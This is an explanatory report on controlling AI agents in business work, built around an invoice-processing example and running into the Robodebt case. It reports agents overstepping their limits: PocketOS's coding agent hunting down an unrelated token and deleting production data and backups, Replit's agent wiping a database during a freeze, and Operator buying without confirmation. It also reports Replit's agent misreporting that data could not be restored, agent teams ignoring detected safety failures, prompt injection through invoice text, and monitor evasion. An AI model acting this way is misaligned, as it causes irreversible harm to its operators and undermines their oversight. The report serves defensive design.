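OpenAI intended Operator to ask the user before making any purchase. The company told Fowler that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". This suggests that the safeguard depended on the model to trigger it.

Fowler wanted prices, but his logins also let Operator pay with the cards saved in those accounts, because paying required no separate permission. With an account that had no saved card, Operator could have done the same search without being able to buy anything. According to AARP, the American organisation for older people, OpenAI's later agent asks for permission before it buys anything, and OpenAI has trained it to refuse bank transfers. Both measures should make a repeat less likely, but a model trained to refuse does so most of the time, not always.

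### Rules that another program can check

Calvanese and colleagues give the example of a university that has to reject late student assignments. The university can prescribe the agent's steps or state what it requires and forbids. Calvanese and colleagues point out that in a process where nobody makes choices, a prohibition is just one more condition on the prescribed steps. A prohibition matters much more with an agent, because it has to hold for every sequence of steps the agent might take.

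The rule against deleting a rejected assignment without informing the student is fairly easy to enforce. The program that deletes files can check for a sent message to that student and block the deletion if there is none. This check doesn't depend on the agent's reasons for deleting the file or on its other earlier actions.

The duty to reject every late assignment is harder to enforce by blocking actions, because an agent can break it by doing nothing. The university could close the upload page at the deadline, or have a program list every late assignment that is still open a day later. The invoice company has the same difficulty with a rule such as "Ask the buyer about any charge that is not on the order." It can make the duty a condition on a later action by having the payment program require the buyer's reply before releasing the money.

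In the payment program, a rule might look like this:

```
if payment.account not in confirmed_accounts:
    refuse("Account not confirmed. Make this invoice an exception.")
```

A developer can read this rule and look for gaps, and it applies equally to agents, scripted robots and clerks.

Some rules can't take this form and have to stay in the instructions, because no program can reliably check whether an agent was polite to a supplier or accepted an implausible excuse. Enforcing rules of this kind on the software that large organisations actually run is also an open research problem, according to Calvanese and colleagues.

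### A separate identity for each agent

To limit an agent, a company must first be able to tell it apart from other users. If an invoice agent uses a clerk's login, it has all the clerk's rights, including those unrelated to invoices. The ledger also records the agent's entries under the clerk's name, and disabling the login to stop the agent locks out the clerk too.

An agent with its own login can have its own permissions, which the company can withdraw without disrupting anyone else's work. For the same reason, two agents with different jobs need separate logins, even if they run on the same model.

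Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that banks are tightening controls on their own agents to keep them from acting outside their limits. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) presents digital identities for agents as a remedy for many of these problems. Mandiant (2026), Google's security consultancy, also asks for clearly identified agents in its yearly report on AI risks. But the protection comes from the permissions attached to an identity, since the identity alone only labels what the agent does.

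### The fewest permissions that suffice

To prepare part deliveries, the invoice agent has to read orders, warehouse receipts and the supplier list, and write draft entries in the ledger. It doesn't need to read salaries, delete entries or create suppliers. The safest way to set its permissions is to start with none and add only what the job requires, because a list of forbidden actions will leave out whatever nobody thought of.

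An incident in April 2026 shows the damage an agent can do with a permission it does not need. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it found login details that did not match. According to the AI Incident Database, it searched the program code without asking, found an access token (a string of characters that works like a password) in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records that the agent deleted the live database and all its backups in nine seconds and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

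PocketOS had created the token only to manage web domains, but Railway's tokens of this type could not be restricted, so it allowed every action, including deletion. PocketOS could still have kept the token out of the agent's reach.

The agent also reached the token because something had blocked its original route. An agent can handle an invoice that no rule covers because it can look for another way, so a company should expect it to look for a way around a limit too. The refusal in the payment program above includes a next step for this reason. A company should also search the agent's files for old passwords and tokens before the agent finds them.

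Permissions must specify content as well as systems. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Mandiant's staff persuaded a company's internal assistant to copy confidential program code to an outside account. The assistant had permission to use GitHub, the website that hosted the account, because the company's developers work there. Permission limited to the company's own GitHub account would have allowed the developers' work and blocked the copy.

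### Caps on spending and volume

An agent with the right permissions can still use them far too often. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from Mandiant's report. A financial services company had an agent that reconciled irregularities in its accounting ledger and could read and change the billing databases. The agent came across a damaged empty value, and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent then tried repeatedly to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the agent disrupted live transactions, although nobody had attacked it.

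The agent had no cap that would stop its work. At roughly $3.30 a call, a cap of 50 calls per record would have stopped it at about $170, and the record would have gone to a person.

The cap should count actions rather than spending, because billing data arrives too late. Amazon's cloud service logs a call within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data about a day later (InfoQ, 2026). Automatic budget stops depend on that data and may take hours to act. At the ledger agent's speed, a five-hour delay would have cost a quarter of a million dollars.

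Caps on payments work in the same way, but they are harder to set. Suppose the invoice agent handles the 1,500 monthly exceptions, about 75 on each working day, and they average €800. A normal day then comes to €60,000, and the cap has to be higher, say €120,000, or it will stop the agent whenever business is brisk. The largest possible loss is the cap multiplied by the time until someone notices:

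*largest loss = cap per day × days until someone notices*

Over three days, that comes to €360,000, which is still a large sum. Narrower caps work better on types of payment whose normal volume is close to zero. For example, the company might limit total payments to each account added in the past month to €2,000, since few honest invoices would reach that limit.

The total paid to each supplier also needs a cap. Rule 6 holds payments above €10,000 for a manager, but two payments of €6,000 to the same supplier would pass. Calvanese and colleagues note that a company can divide an overall spending limit into smaller limits for individual agents. If the company gives five agents limits of €120,000 each without checking the total, they can spend €600,000 between them.

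### Why the agent that changes bank details must not release payments

Rule 5 compares the bank account on an invoice with the one in the supplier list. It protects the company only if whoever wants the payment can't edit the list.

Suppose one agent can both update the supplier list and schedule payments. An email in the name of a packaging supplier gives a new bank account, and the agent updates the list. A week later an invoice arrives with the new account, rule 5 finds a match, and the agent schedules the payment. The payment passes every check because the agent has already changed the record that the check relies on. A clerk with both rights could make the same mistake or commit the fraud deliberately, so accountants have long assigned the two duties to different people.

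The invoice company could divide the work like this:

| | Supplier agent | Invoice agent | Payment script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Suppliers' messages about their details | Invoices, orders, receipts and the supplier list | Approved entries and the supplier list |
| Can do | Draft a change of bank details | Prepare an entry and request payment | Pay confirmed accounts within the caps |
| Can't do | Confirm its own draft or request a payment | Change the supplier list or release money | Read emails or other free text |

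A person confirms the new account by calling the supplier on a number that was in the list before the email arrived. The next section covers how well such approvals work.

Giving two agents separate logins is not enough to separate their duties. If both run on the same model and read the same email, whatever misleads one will probably mislead the other. Suppose a certain kind of fraudulent message deceives each agent 5 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, it would deceive both in 0.25 per cent of cases. If the agents fail on the same messages, the figure stays close to 5 per cent, and the second agent adds almost no protection. The payment script is far less capable, but it adds more protection because it does not use the message as input.

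### Test copies of data

In the best-known case of an agent destroying live data, an AI agent from the company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, had been building an application with the agent for nine days. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent later attributed the deletion to panic at empty query results (Fortune, 2025). But how the mistake was possible is better explained by Replit's use of one database for both testing and live operation, which Lemkin had not realised. SaaStr also writes that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, so Lemkin's warnings were the only safeguard for the data.

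The agent therefore lacked a separate test copy of the database and a login that could not change the live one. Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company then gave its applications separate test and live databases. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that developers must now move changes to the live database by hand. Replit also announced a mode in which the agent can only plan, though SaaStr doubts that this amounts to an enforced freeze.

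Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit and Operator as agents that seemed capable in internal assessments but failed in use. Lemkin had no test system, and he could not have learned this from successful test runs, however many there were.

To test the invoice agent, the company needs more than a copy of the ledger. The email tool should deliver every test message to an internal mailbox, or suppliers will receive questions about last year's invoices. The copy should contain invented bank details, because a copy of the real supplier list is as confidential as the original. The test agent also needs a login that the live systems reject. PocketOS's agent was working in a test environment too, but a single live token let it act outside that environment.

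### Actions that someone can undo

When an agent works on live data, the company can have it carry out each action in a way that can be undone. The agent can mark a ledger entry as a draft, which a clerk can discard. To correct a posted entry, it can add a reversing entry and leave the original in place. When it changes a supplier's address, the program can keep the old one.

Someone should practise restoring data before it becomes necessary. After the deletion, Replit's agent told Lemkin that the database could not be restored, but he recovered the data. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it had no basis for the claim. If Lemkin had believed it, the data would have been lost permanently. Backups must also be kept out of the agent's reach, which was not done at PocketOS.

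Some actions cannot be undone. A company can ask a bank to return a transfer, but it may be too late. It cannot take back a price list that the agent has sent to the wrong customer. Useful limits on disclosures therefore apply before the agent sends anything, by restricting what it may read and which addresses it may write to.

### Delays before actions that no one can undo

A delay gives people time to cancel an action that would otherwise be irreversible. Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to change their mind, but the same command sent directly by a program "ran the deletion immediately, with no way to undo it," according to Railway, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. Railway recovered PocketOS's data anyway. It has since extended the 48 hours to direct commands and delayed the deletion of backups, according to daily.dev's summary of the company's account.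 It also offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens that cover only what the user has agreed to.

Many safeguards in office software are on-screen confirmation windows and warnings, because the designers expected a person to be there. An agent that sends commands directly bypasses them, which is easy to overlook. Before the invoice company moves its agent from the screen to the command line to save money, it should check which safeguards the agent would bypass.

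A change to a supplier's bank details is a good reason to delay payment. The company could wait five working days before making the first payment to the new account, and write to the address it already has for the supplier as soon as someone enters the change. If the request was false, the real supplier then has a chance to object. The company should count the delay in working days, because 48 hours from Friday evening end on Sunday evening, before staff return to work. The agent must not be able to shorten the delay or send the only notice to an address given in the email requesting the change.

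### Invoices that contain instructions

Some documents contain instructions aimed at the agent. Suppose the small print at the bottom of an invoice says to treat the invoice as approved and pay it today. The scripted robot treats the content of a document as data, so it extracts its six fields and never processes that sentence. Even if the sentence ended up in the total field by mistake, the robot would compare it with the purchase order, find no match and flag the invoice as an exception.

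A language model receives the company's rules and the invoice as one stream of text. The program can mark where the invoice begins and tell the model to ignore any instructions after that point. But the marking is also just text, and the model may still follow instructions in the invoice's small print, which is called prompt injection. The injection is "indirect" when the instructions come from a document, web page or tool result that the agent reads rather than from the person talking to it. Indirect injection is the main worry for an invoice agent because anyone who knows the company's email address can send it an invoice.

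Mandiant writes that a single poisoned data source can let intruders in through a trusted agent. Pogorelec reports that prompt injection and poor access controls remain among the main ways in during Mandiant's security tests at companies. The two are connected because text in a document can only make an agent misuse rights it already has.

Companies can use filters that scan incoming text for passages that look like orders, or scan the agent's next action for signs that it has left its task. Developers can also train the model on many documents that contain planted instructions, rewarding it for continuing its original task. Both defences are worth having because they lower the share of attacks that succeed.

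Neither gives a guarantee, and an attacker can try again. If filters and training together stop 99 per cent of malicious invoices, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is

*1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%*

A patient attacker would do better than that by learning from each failure. But stricter filters block more legitimate mail. A filter that wrongly flags 1 per cent of 10,000 invoices a month adds 100 exceptions.

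Attackers can also undo a model's safety training by retraining it. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026) cites work from a Stanford laboratory in which such attacks got past the safeguards of Claude Haiku in 72 per cent of cases and those of GPT-4o in 57 per cent. The sender of an invoice can't retrain the model, so these figures are little guide to how often a sentence planted in an invoice would work. They do support the laboratory's conclusion that safeguards inside the model are not enough on their own. The laboratory's head, Sanmi Koyejo, recommends technical controls on the agent's inputs and actions, but concedes that nobody has yet done a large long-term study of whether organisations with such controls have fewer incidents.

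Permissions limit the harm a planted instruction can do. If the invoice agent does follow the instruction in the small print, it requests a payment to an unconfirmed account, and the payment program rejects the request. The company loses a few minutes. If the agent could also edit the supplier list, the company could lose the whole sum. Limits on reading matter too, because a planted instruction may ask for information. An agent can disclose little if it can look up only the invoices of the supplier it is writing to and reply only to the address in the supplier list. A planted sentence may also end up in the agent's memory as a false entry, as the section on learning described.

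### What tight limits cost

Fowler listed Operator's constant pauses to ask for information among its biggest limitations, even though the pauses protected his passwords. Futurism was blunter when Operator came out, asking what the point was of an agent that needs guidance and permission for ordinary errands.

In an office, limits on an agent create exceptions that staff have to handle. If a clerk has to spend two minutes on each of 10,000 invoices a month before payment, the work takes about 333 hours, or two full-time employees, and the company might as well not have automated it. But if 60 suppliers a month change their bank details and each change requires a ten-minute telephone call, that limit takes only ten hours. Limits are worth the staff time where the action is rare and the possible loss is large. If a company finds its limits too burdensome, it has probably put them on common,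 harmless actions.

Missing permissions can also make an agent seem less capable than it is, as missing tools did in the tests by Bechard and colleagues. If the invoice agent can't read warehouse receipts, it will send every part delivery to a clerk, who may conclude that the model can't handle them.

After the Replit incident, SaaStr recommended starting agents with minimal permissions and extending them as the agents prove reliable. The company might at first allow the invoice agent only to write drafts. Once the agent has passed the tests for part deliveries, it could request payments of up to €500 to accounts that have been in the supplier list for a year. The company can then check the payment program's record of refusals for limits that are too strict. If 200 of the month's refusals concern invoices between €500 and €600 that clerks then approved unchanged, the company can raise the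 €500 limit and keep the others.

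## Human review, monitoring and stopping an agent

Permissions and caps can keep an agent from paying an unconfirmed account, but not from booking an invoice to the wrong cost centre or paying for chairs that never arrived. Someone has to check the agent's work for mistakes like these and be able to stop the agent.

### Four ways to supervise an agent

An approval step holds an action until a named person allows it. A company can require one before every action the agent takes, or only before risky ones. It can also review a sample of cases after the agent finishes, or monitor the agent while it works and stop it when something looks wrong.

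*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual terms for a person's role in overseeing an agent. Someone who approves each decision is "in the loop", someone who monitors the agent and steps in on exceptions is "on the loop", and someone who sets objectives and reviews overall results is "over the loop".

| Arrangement | Where it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before every action | Few actions, each of which could do serious harm | Reviewers stop reading the requests |
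| Approval of risky actions only | A few costly or irreversible actions among many harmless ones | An action that nobody classed as risky goes through |
| Review of a sample afterwards | Many cases, small losses, and errors that staff can correct later | The harm has already happened, and the sample may miss rare errors |
| Live monitoring with power to stop | Fast work in which errors can multiply within hours | People can't watch attentively for long, and alarms catch only what someone thought to measure |

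Having a person approve every action isn't realistic for the invoice company. If the agent takes six actions per invoice, a month's work needs 60,000 approvals. Even at ten seconds each, which is too short to check a purchase order, they would take 167 hours.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends combining types of oversight according to the stakes. A person should approve every change of bank details, because a false one is expensive and hard to undo. A wrong cost centre is a minor error that an accountant can correct the next month, so reviewing a sample is enough. Repeated small payments do little harm individually but add up quickly, so a program should monitor them continuously.

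Requiring approval only for irreversible actions can greatly reduce the number of requests. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a Claude model classified only 0.8 per cent of almost a million tool calls by customers' agents as irreversible. But nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where most changes are easy to undo. Most invoices end in a payment, so the invoice company also needs to set an amount above which the agent must get approval.

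### How many errors a review removes

Suppose the agent now handles all 10,000 invoices a month and gets 200 of them wrong. The company sends 800 to reviewers because the amount is high, the supplier is new or the agent reported low confidence. At four minutes per invoice, the review takes about 53 hours a month, or a third of a full-time job. If the 800 contain 120 of the errors and reviewers catch 75 per cent of those, they remove 90. That leaves 110 errors, made up of 30 that reviewers missed and 80 in invoices that nobody reviewed.

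The general formula is

*errors left = E × (1 − s × r)*

where *E* is the number of errors, *s* is the share of them that the company sends to review, and *r* is the share of those that reviewers catch. Here that gives 200 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.75) = 110.

The choice of cases matters as much as the reviewers' care. Even perfect reviewers would miss the 80 errors outside the 800 cases they check. If the company picked those 800 cases at random, they would contain only about 16 errors, and reviewers would catch 12 of them in the same 53 hours. Reviewing all 10,000 invoices would take 667 hours, the work of four people, and still leave 50 errors. The company can't rely on the agent's stated confidence alone to choose cases, since the most accurate agent on Princeton's dashboard was barely better than chance at telling its successes from its failures.

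Choosing well what to review also helps reviewers stay alert. They find an error about every 27 minutes among the selected 800, but would take more than three hours to find one in a random selection.

### What a clean random sample proves

The 800 selected cases are not typical, so they don't show how many errors the other 9,200 contain. The company needs a random sample for that, and the reasoning is the same as for the 300 test cases before release. If 299 randomly chosen invoices contain no error, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Checking 299 invoices takes about 20 hours. At the 2 per cent error rate in the example, the sample would contain about six errors and would be very unlikely to contain none. If the company wants to allow one error, it has to decide this beforehand and check 473 invoices.

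The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they catch only 75 per cent, finding no errors in a sample of 299 shows only that the error rate is below about 1.3 per cent. To show that it is below 1 per cent, they would have to check 398 and find no errors.

A clean sample, like a passed test, applies only to the version of the agent that was checked, and an agent that learns may be different a week later. In the example from the section on learning, a note about a warehouse move led the agent to send 50 invoices a month to the wrong cost centre. A random sample of 299 invoices would include one or two of these on average, but none in about one month out of five. If the agent's memory changes every week, each version needs its own sample, which raises the work from 20 hours a month to 80. It takes less time to introduce approved changes once a month, then check the invoices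 that used a new note as well as a random sample.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Research on people who supervise machines gives little reason to assume that *r* is high. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) covers operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

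Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as a recommendation to pay an undeserved delivery charge. They make errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it, such as a missing warehouse receipt.

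The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites studies in which people in a hurry relied more on automation and others in which they relied less.

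Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies can even do harm, because a nominal human check makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. Green wants agencies to show evidence that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence to public review. Even so, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes a human in the loop as quickly becoming the default safeguard in US policy.

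Invoice reviewers have an easier job than many of the officials Green writes about, because an order and a receipt usually show whether a payment is correct. The company should still measure how many errors its reviewers catch before it treats their review as a safeguard.

### How people approve and interrupt coding agents

Programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 97 per cent of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users were careless.

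Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

An automatic check by an AI model blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the check would have allowed, so adding human approval would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6 per cent.

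Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a clerk who approves an employer's payments. That could explain a low refusal rate, but it doesn't explain the decline over a session as easily. Willison (2026), a software developer, agrees that constant requests wear people out, but points out that the automatic check still misses 11 per cent of dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

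Claude Code's users were more critical of plans than of single commands, and rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented before starting work. A plan appears once per task and explains what the agent intends to achieve, so it is easier to judge. Some users may have rejected a plan because they preferred another approach, so the figure doesn't measure how many errors they caught.

People also supervise differently as they gain experience. In data Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving steps to watching the work, and it argues against rules requiring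 approval of every action.

This explanation is plausible, but the data don't show whether the interruptions came in time to prevent harm. Programmers can also run the code to see whether it works, whereas a wrong payment can't be told from a right one until someone compares it with the order.

### Requests that reviewers can judge

The invoice company should ask for approval of a whole payment, not of each lookup behind it, and only where a mistake would be costly. It should also put the evidence next to the request:

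```
Pay €8,320 for invoice 88213?
Order 4471:         200 chairs at €40 = €8,000
Warehouse receipt:  200 chairs
Extra charge:       €320 for delivery
Buyer's approval:   not found
Bank account:       unchanged for three years
[Approve]  [Reject]  [Ask the buyer]
```

A program, not the agent, should fill in these lines, as with the form that records an agent's checks. Otherwise the agent could present its own misreading to the reviewer as evidence. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Rejecting a payment should also be as easy as approving it. If approval takes one click and rejection takes a form with five fields, the company discourages corrections, as the annotation experiment did.

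Reviewers can also decide before they see the agent's recommendation. This reduces over-reliance on the agent, but *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) notes that people prefer and trust designs that don't require it. It also takes longer, so the company might use it only for new bank details and the largest payments.

The company can measure *r*, the share of errors that reviewers catch, by planting invoices with known errors among the 800. If reviewers catch 15 of 20, the estimate is 75 per cent, but the true rate could be from about 53 to 89 per cent, so the company needs several months of results to narrow the range. Its payment program must block any planted invoice that a reviewer approves.

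Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The company can avoid this loss of trust by telling reviewers that some cases are tests and identifying each test right after the reviewer's decision, so that nobody blames the agent for a planted error.

Reviewers also need enough time. If someone has to review 800 cases in 27 hours, they have two minutes per case instead of four, and they will skip some checks. Short periods of review spread over the month should work better than two long days before the payment run.

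### AI models as reviewers

A second AI model can check far more cases than people can. *CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) tested how well five models judge the work of agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each model received the task and a screenshot of the final state, then answered "done" or "not done" and gave its confidence. The study compared these answers with the official results of three task sets, one each for macOS, Windows and Linux.

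The table shows the share of correct judgments, with the Brier score in brackets. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability of success and the result, which is 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failed one. Lower scores are better, and a model that always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

| AI reviewer | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% (0.058) | 71% (0.091) | 77% (0.074) |
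| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% (0.063) | 75% (0.099) | 79% (0.081) |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87% (0.105) | 68% (0.167) | 73% (0.141) |
| InternVL-2-8B | 85% (0.097) | 69% (0.142) | 72% (0.118) |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 82% (0.112) | 66% (0.159) | 68% (0.134) |

GPT-4o misjudged whether the task was done in 29 per cent of the Windows tasks, yet its Brier score there is low. Confident mistakes raise that score much more than uncertain ones. So if GPT-4o answered "done" whenever it gave success a probability above 50 per cent, that probability must have been close to 50 per cent for most of its mistakes. A company could then send the uncertain judgments to a person.

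Sumyk and Kosovan also measured how often the models agreed, using Cohen's kappa:

*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*

Here *pₒ* is the observed rate of agreement and *pₑ* is the rate expected by chance. Two reviewers who each pass 90 per cent of invoices would agree on 82 per cent by chance. If they agree on 94 per cent, kappa is 0.67. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a kappa of 0.76 on macOS, 0.66 on Windows and 0.71 on Linux. Sumyk and Kosovan suggest treating disagreement as a sign that a task is ambiguous or that the reviewer needs more evidence.

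All five models are old, and current ones would probably judge the same screenshots better, but they still couldn't detect a duplicate ledger entry that isn't on the screen. So the invoice company should give its AI reviewer the ledger entries, the order and the log of tool calls. CUAAudit measured only whether the agent had finished the task, not whether it had broken a rule while doing it.

Suppose an AI reviewer checks all 10,000 invoices, flags 90 per cent of the errors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the correct invoices. People then check 180 wrong invoices and 490 correct ones, which takes about 45 hours. If they catch 75 per cent of those errors, 65 errors remain, including the 20 that the AI reviewer missed, compared with 110 under the earlier selection. The gain will be smaller if the AI reviewer runs on the same model as the agent.

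### When each agent leaves the check to another

Adding more agents can make it less clear which of them should notice a problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, both had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to find at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

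Nobody could meet both goals. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating the 27 patients needed to meet the safety goal brought the average cost to $1,445 per patient, which was too high to meet the other goal. The researchers could therefore see which goal the agents gave up.

Each team had one project manager and eight programmers, all of them AI agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases found was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by single agents. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of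 a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of single agents' advantage over teams on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, so they found fewer of its failures. When they did find one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. After the researchers controlled statistically for testing the program and finding and fixing its failures, 84 per cent of the single agents' advantage disappeared. The link between these behaviours and performance was weaker for the news recommender.

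Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The gap closed most reliably when the project manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and one agent, which could change any part of the program, was responsible for meeting them. The experiments covered only Claude models and goals that were incompatible by design, so the size of the gap may differ in office work.

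If the invoice company uses separate agents to read invoices, match them and request payment, each may do its part correctly while none checks that the payment as a whole is justified. One agent should make that check, using a short list of what every payment needs. It should be able to hold any invoice but not release money, or it would undo the separation of duties described in the previous section.

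### Monitoring an agent while it works

In live monitoring, a program usually watches the agent and alerts a person when something is wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to detect worrying behaviour and trigger an automatic safeguard or human review. A supervisor checking every 30 minutes could have missed about $25,000 of spending by the runaway ledger agent in Mandiant's report.

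The invoice company can track payments per hour, payments to new accounts and requests that the payment program rejects. It should also set an alarm for an unusual fall in exceptions. If the agent normally passes 75 cases a day to clerks and today passes ten, it may have stopped asking about problems. Too many alarms don't help, though, because Bainbridge found that a mass of flashing red lights confuses operators.

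Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is out of control, and concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. If the warehouse system is down, an invoice agent might use the quantity ordered in place of the quantity received, and every invoice would appear to match. The payment program should stop when there is no receipt, so that someone notices the outage on the first invoice.

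Some monitors also use the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. However, tests for the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), indicate that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for monitoring. Tool calls and ledger entries are safer evidence for the invoice company because they record what the agent did.

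### Stopping an agent and taking over its work

To stop an agent, the company should disable its login and close its queue, because the agent may ignore an instruction to stop. The Replit agent ignored eleven warnings from Lemkin. Any clerk should be able to shut an agent down without asking permission, and nobody should be blamed for a false alarm.

Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. An aircraft in the air can't just be switched off, but most invoices can wait a day, so the monitoring program can stop the agent by itself and leave the investigation to people. They will find invoices at every stage:

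| State of the invoice | What staff should do |
|---|---|
| The agent has read it but entered nothing | Return it to the queue |
| The ledger holds a draft entry | Check the draft, or discard it and start again |
| The agent has scheduled a payment | Hold the payment until someone has checked the order, receipt and account |
| The money has left | Check the payment and, if it was wrong, ask the bank and the supplier to return it |
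| The agent has sent a question or a promise | Find the message and deal with the reply, which no agent will now read |

The program around the model has to record each of these stages as it happens. Without that record, staff may enter an invoice again and pay it twice.

By the time anyone stops the agent, it has probably been making the mistake for a while. If the mistake began three working days earlier, the agent has handled about 1,500 invoices since then, and checking them all would take 100 hours. Staff should start with payments that haven't gone out, because they can still hold those. They can then narrow the rest to invoices affected by the same cause, such as a particular note in the agent's memory.

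Meanwhile, about 500 new invoices arrive every working day. If a routine invoice takes a clerk three minutes and an exception ten, that is about 34 hours of work a day, enough for more than four full-time clerks. The company may no longer employ that many. If it has kept its old scripted robot, it can use the robot to process the 425 routine invoices and leave the 75 exceptions to two clerks. But someone has to run the robot on a few test invoices every month, or its selectors may no longer match the screens when the company needs it.

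The clerks also have to know how to do the work. Bainbridge observed that skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored a machine for a long time may have become an inexperienced one. The first people to supervise an automated process have usually done the job by hand, but their successors never will have done it. Bainbridge suggests letting operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, and notes that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training because people rarely have to step in.

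Clerks at the invoice company could handle 150 of the month's 1,500 exceptions from start to finish without seeing the agent's answer. The company could also use their decisions as the correct answers when testing the agent. Twice a year, it could switch the agent off for a day and count the invoices still waiting that evening.

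## Records and responsibility when an automated process does harm

People harmed by an automated process want to know what went wrong and who has to put it right. If the process is a script, someone can usually find the faulty rule and the people who approved it. But even an easily found fault can do serious damage if nobody with the power to stop the software acts on it.

### Robodebt, a simple rule that was wrong

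Australian officials designed the Robodebt scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Under the scheme, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people from July 2015 to November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, an Australian financial regulator.

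Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. The software divided the annual income evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as what the person had earned in each one. An expert who examined the method for the official inquiry wrote on Austaxpolicy that it was completely flawed, because it assumed steady earnings throughout the year. Many recipients, especially students, did not have steady earnings.

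A student might earn A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then have no income and correctly claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The software averages the annual income of A$19,500 to A$750 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$150 (a simplified rule), the software calculates an overpayment of A$300 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The student, who owes nothing, receives a demand for A$3,900.

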